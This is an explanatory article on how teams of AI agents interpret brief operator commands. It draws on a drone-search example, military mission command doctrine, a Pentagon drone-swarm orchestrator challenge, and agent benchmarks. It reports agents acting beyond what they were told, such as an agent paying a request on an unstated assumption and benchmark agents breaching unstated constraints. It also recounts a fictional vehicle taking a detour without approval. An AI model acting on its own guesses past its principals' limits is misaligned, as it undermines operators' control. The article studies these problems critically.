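# How teams of AI agents interpret brief, high-level commands

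## What does a coarse command leave open?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each step as it goes. Some agents work only with software, searching files or sending messages, and others steer robots. One person can direct many agents at once, usually with a sentence, a goal or a rough drawing, because writing out every step for each agent would take too long. A coarse command is a short instruction that states an aim and leaves most of the execution open. The agents must fill in the rest, and the choices they make separately have to fit together.

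The operator is the person who gives the command, and the operator's meaning is the one that counts, even when another looks sensible. In many systems the command goes first to an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the work and hands tasks to other agents, its subagents. In other systems every agent receives the command directly. The operator's intent is what the operator wants to be true at the end, why, and within which limits. Much of it usually goes unsaid, and agents have no direct access to it, so they act on a reading, which is one definite interpretation of the command with the open details filled in. Armies have long trained officers to give and receive brief orders like this, and they call the practice mission command.

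### Six drones and a valley

Suppose an operator on a civilian search tells six drones late one afternoon, "Search the valley before dark. Keep clear of the school." A human volunteer would probably set off with only those instructions, but a drone's flight software needs much more detail.

A command to search a valley before dark and stay clear of the school leaves a team of drones with several things to settle. The team needs to know what counts as searched. One fast pass with an ordinary camera covers a lot of ground but misses anyone lying under trees, while two slow passes with a thermal camera find more people but may not finish in time. The team also needs to know which ground to search first and how far from the school is "clear". The right distance depends on why the operator mentioned the school, since avoiding noise during an exam requires a different distance than avoiding a rescue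 helicopter landing on the playing field. A drone that finds someone could hover and call for help, drop lower for a better look, or mark the spot and carry on in case there is a second person. The command also leaves open which drone covers which part of the valley and when each one should turn back, which depends on how much battery it needs to get home and whether "before dark" is the deadline for the last picture or the last landing.

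The command does not even say whom the drones are looking for.

Two readings of the command will matter most in what follows. On the likeliest-first reading, the drones start where people are most likely to be, along the paths, the stream and around the hut, and search the remaining ground if the light lasts. On the even-coverage reading, they divide the whole valley into equal parts and search each to the same standard. Both readings fit the operator's words. Likeliest-first gives a better chance of an early find but may leave whole slopes unseen at nightfall. Even coverage takes longer to reach the best spots, but by nightfall the operator can say something about every part of the valley.

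### Ambiguous and underspecified commands

A command is ambiguous when its words have more than one meaning. For example, "the school" could mean the building or the grounds around it. A command is underspecified when its words and the available context together don't settle which actions the operator wants. "Search the valley" gives no search order, so the order is underspecified unless the context supplies it. The two problems often occur together.

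She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, distinguish ambiguity, which belongs to language itself, from underspecification, which arises between a request and its context. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask for confirmation, and it pays, on an assumption the user never stated. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, includes similar instructions. One is to "clear" notifications, which might mean archiving, deleting, publishing or resolving them, and another is to "finalize" something, which might mean saving it or going ahead with a purchase. In a cluster of five cases with unclear or contradictory instructions, no model pointed out the problem to the user. The models happened to pick the less risky interpretation,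 which the study calls "safety-by-luck". Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a harmless result is poor evidence that an agent noticed the choice it was making.

The same command can be clear in one context and underspecified in another. If the operator had briefed the drones an hour earlier about a lost walker, last seen at the ford at noon, "Search the valley before dark" would point strongly to searching the likeliest places first, starting at the ford. If the drones had instead been told that a water company was about to open a dam upstream and wanted to be certain the valley was empty, every corner would matter equally, and they would need to cover the valley evenly. With neither briefing, they have no good basis for choosing between these approaches.

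Researchers use these terms differently. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for long pieces of work, uses ambiguity as the general term. It includes semantic ambiguity, where each of several interpretations leads to a different but possibly complete answer, and underspecification, where an agent cannot succeed without some missing fact. This definition of underspecification is narrower than the one She and colleagues use, and it fits the valley example less well because the drones would complete some kind of search rather than get stuck.

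Some gaps in a command do more harm than others, depending on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks: a complete one, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or absent. They ran five language models on every version, three times in each of four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored whether an agent finished the job separately from whether it stayed within the permitted limits.

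When goals were unclear, completion fell 57.2 percentage points below the level for complete instructions. When context was unclear, agents used on average 66,600 more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but were no more successful. Unclear constraints produced the most worrying result, because completion dropped by only 2.1 points while compliance with the constraints dropped by 73.0. Some of that drop comes from the study's design. Huang and colleagues held agents to the original constraints even in the versions that never mentioned them, so agents could comply only through luck or caution. Nobody answered the agents' questions, either. Still, an operator will also hold agents to an intended limit, whether or not they were told about it.

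The drones' constraint is to stay clear of the school. A drone that takes "clear" to mean thirty metres away can still deliver a complete map on time. The operator would notice a failed search, but couldn't tell from the map alone that the drone had spent ten minutes beside the playground.

A command can also leave the target of an action unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five coding-agent setups on 69 families of tasks modelled on real incidents in software operations. It varied how clearly an instruction conveyed the intent, how firmly it identified the target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. Unclear targets were the main source of actions on the wrong thing. Cues about the possible spread of damage only weakly affected what the agents did, which is discouraging because a careful person would slow down at those cues. In the valley, the equivalent mistake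 would be to search the wrong side valley or avoid the wrong school.

### What a team has to agree on

All these experiments tested agents working alone. A lone drone may well choose the wrong reading of the operator's command, but everything it does afterwards will follow from that one reading, whereas six drones given the same command can act on six different readings.

Each drone can safely decide some details alone, such as how to fly around a pylon, at what angle to hold its camera over a steep bank, or from which end to begin its own strip of ground. It does no harm if drone 2 begins in the north and drone 5 in the south. The drones need to agree when the right choice for one depends on what the others choose, or when the operator has to combine their results. Most of the gaps in the valley command require such agreement, and one of them, which drone covers what, would not arise with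 a single drone.

If one drone marks its strip as "searched" after a single high pass and another only after two low ones, the same colour on the operator's map stands for two different things. If all six drones converge when one finds the person, the rest of the search stops, but if each assumes that another will stay, they may lose the person again. Each drone can largely decide when to turn back from its own battery charge, but the ground it leaves unfinished affects the whole team. Each can also choose its own distance from the school without getting in the others' way, but a team is only as careful about such a limit as its least careful member. If five drones stay 300 metres away and the sixth stays 50, the team has kept a distance of only 50 metres.

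A team that mixes the two main readings can leave ground unsearched. If the valley is divided into twelve strips and each drone can search two before dark, six drones using even coverage finish all twelve. Suppose instead that three drones use even coverage and three use likeliest-first. The even-coverage drones search six strips and leave the other six to their teammates. The likeliest-first drones search along the stream and the paths, partly over ground that the even-coverage drones are already covering. By nightfall the team has searched some places twice and has seen little of the other six strips beyond the paths. Each drone behaved sensibly on its own, but an operator who intended either reading would not have asked for this result.

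The drones do not all have to do the same thing. Putting two on the paths and four on the strips might be a better plan than having all six follow either reading alone, provided that they all know about it and someone tells the operator which ground remains. They need a shared reading, one that all of them act on, so that their choices fit together.

If each of the six drones picked one of the two readings by tossing a fair coin, all six would match with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. Even if each drone independently had a 90 percent chance of choosing the reading the operator meant, the chance that all six would choose it would be only 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Real agents are seldom independent. Six copies of one language model, given the same words, will probably favor the same reading, which makes agreement more likely but also makes it more likely that all six are wrong together.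 An orchestrator that chooses one reading for everybody has a similar effect. The tasks it passes on are also short commands, with gaps for the subagents to fill. Teams of language-model agents face this problem constantly.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026, the US military's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It offered companies up to $100 million in awards to build an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes this as a layer of technology that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can execute. Part of the motive is a shortage of people. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms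 with a $100M challenge* explains that commanders cannot spare a soldier for every drone.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, asked for technology that accepts "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The valley command includes three of the four: an effect (a searched valley), a constraint (the school) and a time (dark). It doesn't include priorities, so it leaves open whether to search the most likely places first or cover the valley evenly.

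The challenge's sample commands vary a good deal in how much they leave open. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives one from the guidance for industry, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which names the vehicles and a standard formation and leaves little open besides spacing and speed. Another orders the vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a certain line, so its effect depends heavily on what counts as a threat. Strachan's *Team Players* quotes a third, which is built much like the valley command: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." It does not say which vehicles should go, or which instruction takes priority if the ship's radar reaches beyond twenty kilometres. Strachan worries that a small difference in phrasing could change what a fleet does, because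 robots require exact tasks while language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions.

Agents often won't be able to ask the operator to clarify a command. Breaking Defense reports that the guidance requires an orchestrator to work over an intermittent connection to the operator, and to show operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

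Companies had until 25 January to apply. Those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days of being notified. Harder stages were to follow over about six months, and any company that failed a stage would drop out. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had joined two of the selected companies. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm or choosing targets. But the system that translates a command may also fill in details the command leaves out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) later reported that Google had also made a successful submission but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

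On 19 November 2026 the Department of War (formerly the US Defense Department) announced that it had advanced the program and would publish the results when the challenge ends. Newsroom America's report on the announcement, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), describes a single operator directing a mixed fleet of vehicles, but gives no figures on how often an orchestrator interpreted a command as the operator intended.

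## How do armies give brief orders, and how often are they understood?

At least one experiment has measured how often officers interpret a brief order as their commander meant it. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, reported it in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000). Sixteen company commanders faced situations that their orders had not foreseen, and Shattuck compared their decisions with what their superiors wanted. The superiors judged that the two matched about half the time, even though the company commanders were professional officers who had just spent a week planning the operation.

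### What and why, but not how

Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, defines it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Armies use it because nobody at headquarters knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to direct a whole battle, and the people on the spot often understand a change better than their superiors do. A commander therefore writes what the Army calls a mission order, which gives the result to attain and only the coordination the units need, but not the method.

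The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) describes a spectrum from mission command to prescriptive command, in which a commander issues detailed instructions and expects strict compliance. Commanders work somewhere between the two. Inexperienced teams need more detail, and teams with little mutual trust need tighter control.

Even the term "mission command" has caused confusion. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) explains that the US Army had been using the term for a philosophy, a formal category of military activity and the computer systems that supported it. The 2019 manual uses the term only for the philosophy.

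The core of a mission order is the commander's intent, a statement that subordinates fall back on when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. version may contain the purpose of the operation, the key tasks the whole force must perform, and the end state, which is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation ends. The Australian version replaces the key tasks with a brief account of the method, and adds resources and constraints where they matter. "Method" here means only what the whole force has to accomplish on the way to the end state, and subordinates still decide how to do it. Both armies want the statement short because people far from headquarters have to remember it. The U.S. Army expects soldiers two levels down to know it, and tells commanders to write it themselves and deliver it face to face if they can, so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear.

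American wildfire crews learn a civilian version. *Leader's Intent*, a training page from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, defines the purpose as why the crew needs to do the job and the end state as how things should look once the crew has succeeded.

The operator in the valley could use the same form: "A walker is missing. Someone saw her at the ford at noon, and she may not survive a night outdoors. Search the likeliest places first. By dark I want her found, or a map of the ground we haven't covered. Pupils are sitting an exam, so stay far enough from the school that they can't hear you." This order takes perhaps twenty seconds to say, sets the order of the search, and lets the drones work out how far to stay from the school. The operator still hasn't specified which drone goes where or what counts as covered.

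### A Prussian idea with a patchy record

The idea developed in the Prussian army, where it was called *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, traces it to a cabinet order of 16 December 1858, which warned generals that intervening too early would keep junior officers from learning independence. That independence became more important as breech-loading rifles forced armies to stop attacking in columns, because junior officers had more to decide for themselves once the troops spread out. The U.S. Army gives much of the credit for the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Moltke held that no plan could extend with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so commanders should issue only the most essential orders.

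Other officers resisted for decades. An infantry attack needed many units to move and fire together, and they feared this coordination would fail if each officer improvised, so they wanted uniform drills. The army's 1888 field manual and 1906 drill regulations nevertheless committed it to letting officers act independently.

Historians dispute how consistently German officers used their own judgment in carrying out orders. Stahel draws on Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found that junior commanders seldom acted without consulting a superior. Senior officers directed them closely, helped by better radios and by leading from the front. In 1944 the head of training for a reserve army put deviation from orders at 5 percent. Generals, however, often went well beyond their orders, and sometimes against them, out of ambition or rivalry. The divisions Sigg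 studied were mostly defending, which may have left their junior officers less freedom than usual to act on their own.

Boff's *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command* calls German mission command in the First World War a fiction everywhere except at the very lowest levels. Gross, in *Development of Operational Thinking in the German Army in the World War Era*, also finds that it did not work quite as its supporters imagine. In Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), Colonel Bernd Horn concedes that the Canadian Army had praised mission command for years without necessarily practising it. Stahel concludes that mission command never had a golden age, so designers of AI teams have no finished method to copy. Radios tempted commanders to direct each unit themselves, and an operator with a good link to six drones will feel the same temptation.

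### Two surprises for each company

Shattuck's experiment, published in *Military Review*, involved four active-duty US battalions: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, divided into companies. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They believed the whole exercise was practice in writing orders.

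An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer complete their own missions but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, they had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. In both situations, the battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to guide a good response. Each battalion commander said what he expected every company commander to do. The company commanders, who had not heard this, said what they would do, and the battalion commander compared their responses with his own. Sixteen officers each responded to two situations, which produced 32 episodes.

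The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses (53 percent) as matching their intent. Shattuck thought this was too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misinterpreted the available information and arrived at the expected action by coincidence. In three others, the action differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had named, but he accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding those six leaves 11 matches (34 percent).

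That lower figure may slightly understate how often the orders were understood. Mission command requires a subordinate to serve the commander's purpose, not to choose the same action, and the battalion commanders were well placed to judge whether the three different actions served it. Excluding only the coincidences leaves 14 of 32, or 44 percent. The coincidences have to be excluded because those three officers matched their commander by luck, which gave the commander no reason to expect a match next time. The same is true of the agents in *AgentAbstain* that happened to pick the safer interpretation.

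The 34 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 32 episodes. If the episodes were independent, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 20 to 52 percent. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each officer answered twice and groups of four worked from the same statement of intent. The investigator also designed every situation to upset the plan, so the figures measure how well officers coped with surprises, not how often ordinary orders go wrong. Even at the generous figure of 53 percent each, four independent company commanders would all satisfy the battalion commander only about 8 percent of the time.

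The mismatches occurred even though the companies had already briefed their plans back. A backbrief, in which subordinates tell the commander before acting how they will carry out the task, mainly tests the plan. Shattuck explains that a sound plan is not enough because commanders form their intent around one picture of the coming battle, and subordinates need the intent only when the battle departs from that picture. They must then apply it to circumstances the commander may never have considered. Shattuck's what-if test compares what the commander and subordinates separately say should happen in an imagined situation. It exposed misunderstandings that remained after two weeks of planning and briefing.

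The company commanders who matched their superior's intent tended to start by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They also tended to refer to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and to recognise that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

The company commanders who failed to match it generally never mentioned the statement of intent. One wanted to reposition his company, although the enemy would have struck its flank during the move. A few refused to act until they had more information. Others failed to use the facts they had about the enemy, or kept to their assigned mission after a major event nearby had put the larger aim at risk. In some cases, the battalion commander and company commander used a word differently. If they don't mean the same thing by "delay", for example, the company commander can follow the order faithfully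 and still do the wrong thing.

Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commander did not appear more likely to give matching responses, even though time served ranged from a week to 21 months. With only sixteen officers, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, though a large one would have been harder to miss.

### What the commander leaves unsaid

Some of the trouble starts with how commanders write. Shattuck cites a study in which Gary Klein collected 97 statements of intent. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Such statements often departed from doctrine on content and structure.

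Shattuck also describes a brigade commander at the National Training Center who prided himself on clear statements of intent. One of his written statements was long and mostly told each unit what to do, so any unit that could not complete its tasks would automatically have failed the intent. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, he was somewhat frustrated and told him to take care of one thing, because otherwise another task force would not get through. Shattuck thought this remark was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written one. It gave a single priority and the reason for it, so the battalion commander would still have known what mattered if the route or the timing changed.

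Even a well-written statement leaves a lot out. The Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann divide intent into an explicit part, which the commander states, and an implicit part, made up of unstated expectations. Farrell (2004), in *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning*, illustrates the division with an order to capture a hill. One staff member may take it to mean capturing the hill with as little damage as possible, and another may think of using only aircraft. Pigeau and McCann trace such expectations to personal style and experience, military training and tradition, and the values of the wider culture. They define command and control as establishing common intent to achieve coordinated action.

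Farrell attributes these expectations to the people who receive the order. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, attribute them to the commander, and point out that two commanders could issue identical statements and mean very different things. Misunderstandings arise where the two sets of expectations differ. The operator in the valley may be worried about a rescue helicopter while the drones assume the worry is noise, and neither side would think to mention it.

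Farrell observed a two-week planning exercise in 2004 in which staff from the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Britain had conflicting, unspoken expectations of their commander. The German participants expected high-level guidance, the British expected the commander to take a close part in the planning, and the Americans expected something in between. Farrell rated the staff's common intent as medium to low, and they never produced the order that the planning was for. Poor preparation and a reorganisation in the first days also hurt them, so the exercise can't show how much of the failure came from the differing expectations.

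Orvis and colleagues tested a simple method for training soldiers to understand their leader's intent, with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. The leader describes a situation, asks a series of "what if" questions, and discusses the team's answers and reasons with them. Each team spent 45 to 75 minutes working through one tactical scenario and one about a social problem within the unit. Afterwards, 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent, and team members' answers matched the leader's more closely than before.

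The design makes the result hard to interpret. There was no control group, and the researchers devised the measure of agreement for this study and took it straight after the discussion. Some of the leaders were also fellow students whom the researchers picked at random that day, so their teams did not yet know them as leaders. The study gives some reason to think that talking through imagined cases brings answers closer together in the short run, but it is unknown whether the soldiers would have done better in a real surprise weeks later. Pigeau and McCann themselves, in their foreword to Stouffer and Farley's collection, call intent one of the most difficult psychological concepts to study.

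### Freedom against synchronisation

A commander who leaves the method open also gives up some ability to coordinate units. Shattuck gives the example of Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign. General Moshe Dayan said he could show a unit's commander the Suez Canal on a map, assign a line of advance and a 48-hour deadline, and tell him not to signal for more men, arms or vehicles. The units had to report their progress, but Dayan had kept almost no means of influencing the battle. He later described his army's capacity for misadventure as "limitless". At one point in the campaign, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective.

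The brigades seem to have understood their own goals well enough, but orders of this kind gave them no information about one another. The brigade commander in California had made the opposite mistake by tying his units so closely to one plan that they had little room to respond when it failed. According to Shattuck, an enemy who can choose among ten courses of action has a clear advantage over a commander whose superior has left him only one.

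Doctrine deals with this partly by varying the amount of control within a single operation. The U.S. Army wants precise synchronisation while helicopters fly in and land troops, but much less detail for what the troops do on the ground afterwards. The Australian Defence Force cites General John Monash's 1918 attack on the French village of Hamel, which succeeded within 93 minutes. Monash preferred to lead with tanks, but his subordinates wanted infantry to advance behind a moving curtain of artillery fire. He judged that either plan could work and accepted theirs. Then he worked out the coordination in detail, visited commanders three levels below him to make sure they understood their roles, and insisted that everyone keep to the plan once the fighting began.

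Australian doctrine sets two tests for a subordinate who is considering departing from the plan. The action must further the higher commander's intent, and its benefits must outweigh the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation. The subordinate should tell the commander first if there is time, and otherwise act and report as soon as possible. The doctrine treats a missed opportunity as a worse fault than an honest error of judgment.

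A drone that glimpses a red jacket beyond the edge of its strip faces the same decision. Investigating clearly serves the purpose of the search, but the plan relies on that drone to cover its strip. If it leaves without telling the other five, the final map may show ground as searched that no camera has seen. Messaging them lets it investigate while avoiding most of this problem. Battery changes, however, need a timetable if all six drones share one small landing site, because initiative there would only cause collisions.

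### Which of the supports do machines have?

Mission command depends on much that isn't in the orders. The U.S. Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and attributes shared understanding to common doctrine, schooling and professional language. AI agents have some of these to an unusual degree and lack others.

Six drones that run copies of one language model share their training more completely than any group of officers could, but the operator does not share it. Officers learn their doctrine in the same system as their commanders, whereas a general-purpose model learns mostly from the writing of strangers, so its standard for a properly searched hillside may come from another rescue service. In Pigeau and McCann's terms, the model's training probably includes plenty of material on cultural expectations and some on professional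 ones, but the model has no information about this operator's habits unless someone supplies it. Drones with software from several makers may not even share the same training with each other.

Common terms are easier to provide. An operator can write down once what "searched" and "clear" mean and give every drone the same definitions. This removes a known cause of error with little effort, though it won't settle every case, since Shattuck's officers disagreed about words their own doctrine defined. Passing on the purpose is also easy. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* states that mission command requires any leader who takes over to grasp the mission's purpose at once. A replacement drone could receive that purpose in a fraction of a second if someone had recorded it.

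Commanders and subordinates need to trust each other. According to the Australian Defence Force, subordinates use their initiative only when they believe the commander will support them after an honest mistake. A drone doesn't need that reassurance because it has no career to protect. Its operator still needs a reason to trust it, though, and soldiers develop such trust largely through long experience together. Time together made no visible difference in Shattuck's experiment, so familiarity may build confidence faster than understanding. This would be especially dangerous with agents that talk fluently.

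*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that armies should extend mission command to machines. Its authors want to replace "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. They define this as a person directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. Such control needs a dependable radio link, which an enemy can disrupt, and it slows a fast machine to human speed. Under meaningful human command, a person sets the intent and the limits, and the machine acts on its own within them. It may also divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines. The term comes from Devitt (2023), who proposed that commanders write directives in advance, much as patients do for their medical care.

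In their fictional example, a soldier needs urgent surgery, aircraft cannot get through, and the commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, ranging from fast and exposed to slow and hidden. The commander picks the middle one and gives a short order that puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report immediately if the risk of detection rises above normal limits. If a detour adds more than 5 percent to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle briefs the mission back to the commander, including its route and main constraints, and sets off.

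On a dusty track, the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey, so it goes ahead and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only workable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, reasoning that the commander most wanted to save the soldier's life. The commander approves once the link returns.

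The order is much better than "take him to the hospital". It ranks two aims that will conflict, sets a numerical limit on the vehicle's freedom, and specifies when the vehicle should report. But the commander asked for notice of a long detour without saying whether the vehicle should wait for an answer, or what it should do if no answer could come, and the story depends on that omission. Hepworth and colleagues wrote a vehicle that guesses correctly. A different machine given the same order could stop at the tree and keep trying the radio while the soldier's condition worsened.

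This weakens the conclusions they draw from the story. In 2020 Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command suit machines. He answered yes for accepting risk, no for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four mixed answers to yes, though they limit shared understanding to functional confidence in the machine and say its initiative has to stay within bounds. They base the change partly on the story, in which the vehicle understands because the story was written that way. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only from the human side and have not defined it for the machine.

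The story also involves only one vehicle. An operator in the valley could give an order in the same form: search the most likely places first, spend no more than ten minutes within earshot of the school, report any change that would leave a strip unsearched, and carry on with the last agreed plan if the link fails. But a limit that is clear for one drone can be ambiguous for six. If each drone takes the ten minutes as its own allowance, the pupils may hear an hour of noise.

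## How can an agent work out what a short command means?

Even a single drone has to choose how to interpret the operator's command. It could take the words literally and do anything that satisfies them, in which case one fast pass at high altitude would count as searching the valley before dark. Or it could infer what the operator was trying to achieve and choose a search that serves that goal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example of a misread request in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

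A report for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), sorts instructions into seven types, roughly in order of how much interpretation and background knowledge they require.

| Type | Example | What the robot has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Carry an object from A to B | Its own path |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | Which car, and behind it from whose viewpoint |
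| 3. Performance condition | Go there undetected | What would keep it hidden on this ground |
| 4. Determining the task | Check the route before the unit leaves | Which objects and actions matter |
| 5. Adapting the task | Break off to recover a casualty | When a new task outranks the assigned one |
| 6. Several people | Requests from different team members | Who means what, and whose request comes first |
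| 7. No regular human input | A desired end state | Which tasks would help bring it about |

In the first three types, the robot knows its task and only chooses how to do it, but from the fourth onward it also has to reason about the purpose. "Keep clear of the school" belongs to the third type and "Search the valley before dark" to the fourth, because the drone has to decide where to look and for what. Holder warns that the order of the types may not hold in every application. In particular, dealing with several people is a separate difficulty that can accompany any of the other types.

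### A calculation with two goals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives one way to do this:

P(g | u, s) ∝ P(u | g, s) × P(g | s)

Here g is a possible goal, u is the operator's words and s is the situation. P(g | s) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the operator speaks. P(u | g, s) is the likelihood, the probability that an operator with that goal would choose those words. Multiplying the two for each goal and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the operator speaks.

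Suppose the drone considers only two goals, finding people quickly and covering the valley evenly, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. (All figures here are invented.) An operator who wants people found quickly would say "search the valley" with probability 0.5. One who wants even coverage would say it with probability 0.2, because they are more likely to say "the whole valley" or "every part of it". Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.35 and 0.06, so the probability that the operator wants people found quickly rises to 0.35 / 0.41, or about 0.85.

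The next words are "before dark". Someone worried about a walker spending the night outdoors would naturally say this, so the phrase has a likelihood of 0.6 under the first goal. An operator clearing the valley before a dam opens would more likely name the hour of the release, so its likelihood under the second goal is 0.1. The same calculation raises the probability that the goal is finding people to about 0.97. The drone's odds for that goal started at 7 to 3, and the first phrase multiplied them by 2.5 and the second by 6, giving 35 to 1.

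The second pair of likelihoods should describe an operator who has already said "search the valley". If operators usually say the two phrases together, an agent that treats them as independent will count much of the same evidence twice.

The low figure of 0.2 depends on what the operator could have said instead. Linguists call this kind of reasoning pragmatics, and it owes much to the philosopher Paul Grice. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "some of the apples are red". People usually take this to mean that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. A literal reader would not infer this, because they consider only the words the speaker used.

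The priors can come from a briefing, records of earlier searches or the operator's habits. A designer with none of these can give every goal the same prior. Likelihoods can come from past commands whose purpose is known, or from a language model that estimates how natural a phrase would be for someone with a given goal. A language model can also interpret a command directly, without explicit probabilities. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, gave a model the history of a player's commands and the current state of a cooking game. If the player had asked for chopped tomatoes and then said "one more", the model could infer that the player wanted another chopped tomato. This works well enough when the history makes the command clear, but the model also relies on an implicit prior that an operator can't easily inspect.

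A wrong prior can cause serious errors. Suppose the right prior for finding people on the day of the dam release was 0.1. The operator's two phrases together multiply the odds by 15, so the correct posterior would be about 0.63, which is far too uncertain to ignore the other goal. A drone that still used a prior of 0.7 would again reach 0.97, and the mistake would not be visible from that figure. Leaving a goal off the list is even worse. If the operator is looking for a smouldering campfire and the drone's list doesn't include fires, that goal has a prior of zero, and nothing the operator says can raise it.

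### Words and actions together

If an operator gives the command and then sends two volunteers running to the ford, an agent can learn more about the goal from that action than from the command. Inverse planning means working backward from what people do to a goal that would make sense of it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combines inverse planning with language in a system called CLIPS.

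CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan in mind for both partners and mentions only a few important steps. For each possible goal, the program computes a reasonable joint plan. It then calculates the probability of the person's movements under that plan, and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the person's words as a partial summary of it. It multiplies the two probabilities, following Bayes' rule with equal priors.

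When an assistant infers a person's goal, it has to leave its own behaviour out of the evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant that has stood still so far might otherwise conclude that the person's goal needs no help. For example, a drone waiting on its landing pad could take its own waiting as a sign that it isn't needed, and stay there.

CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles with coloured keys, doors and gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. In one puzzle, the player asks for a single red key, but the gem she is heading for lies behind two red doors, so CLIPS fetches two keys. In a household problem, someone puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", so a helpful assistant brings three of each.

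In the puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. A perfect score was impossible because some puzzles did not contain enough information to determine the goal. One hundred people, who each judged 15 of the puzzles, averaged 0.67. CLIPS also selected 97 percent of the keys and doors that would help most, compared with 54 percent for a literal program that followed each instruction in the most efficient way. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, did worse than both, but that result is little evidence of how the models of late 2026 would do.

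The literal programs also had to choose when several red keys matched the instruction. One version picked a key at random, and the other took whichever was quickest. A program that follows a command literally therefore still fills the gaps in it, but without considering what the person wants.

CLIPS chooses the action that works best on average across all the goals that remain possible, weighted by their probability, rather than acting only on the most probable one. Asked to open "the red door" when there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the gems the player might want. The drone in the valley, with odds of 35 to 1 that the operator wants it to find people, should still cover the valley evenly if wrongly searching for people would be more than 35 times as bad as wrongly covering the valley evenly. The drone could also ask the operator, which CLIPS could not do.

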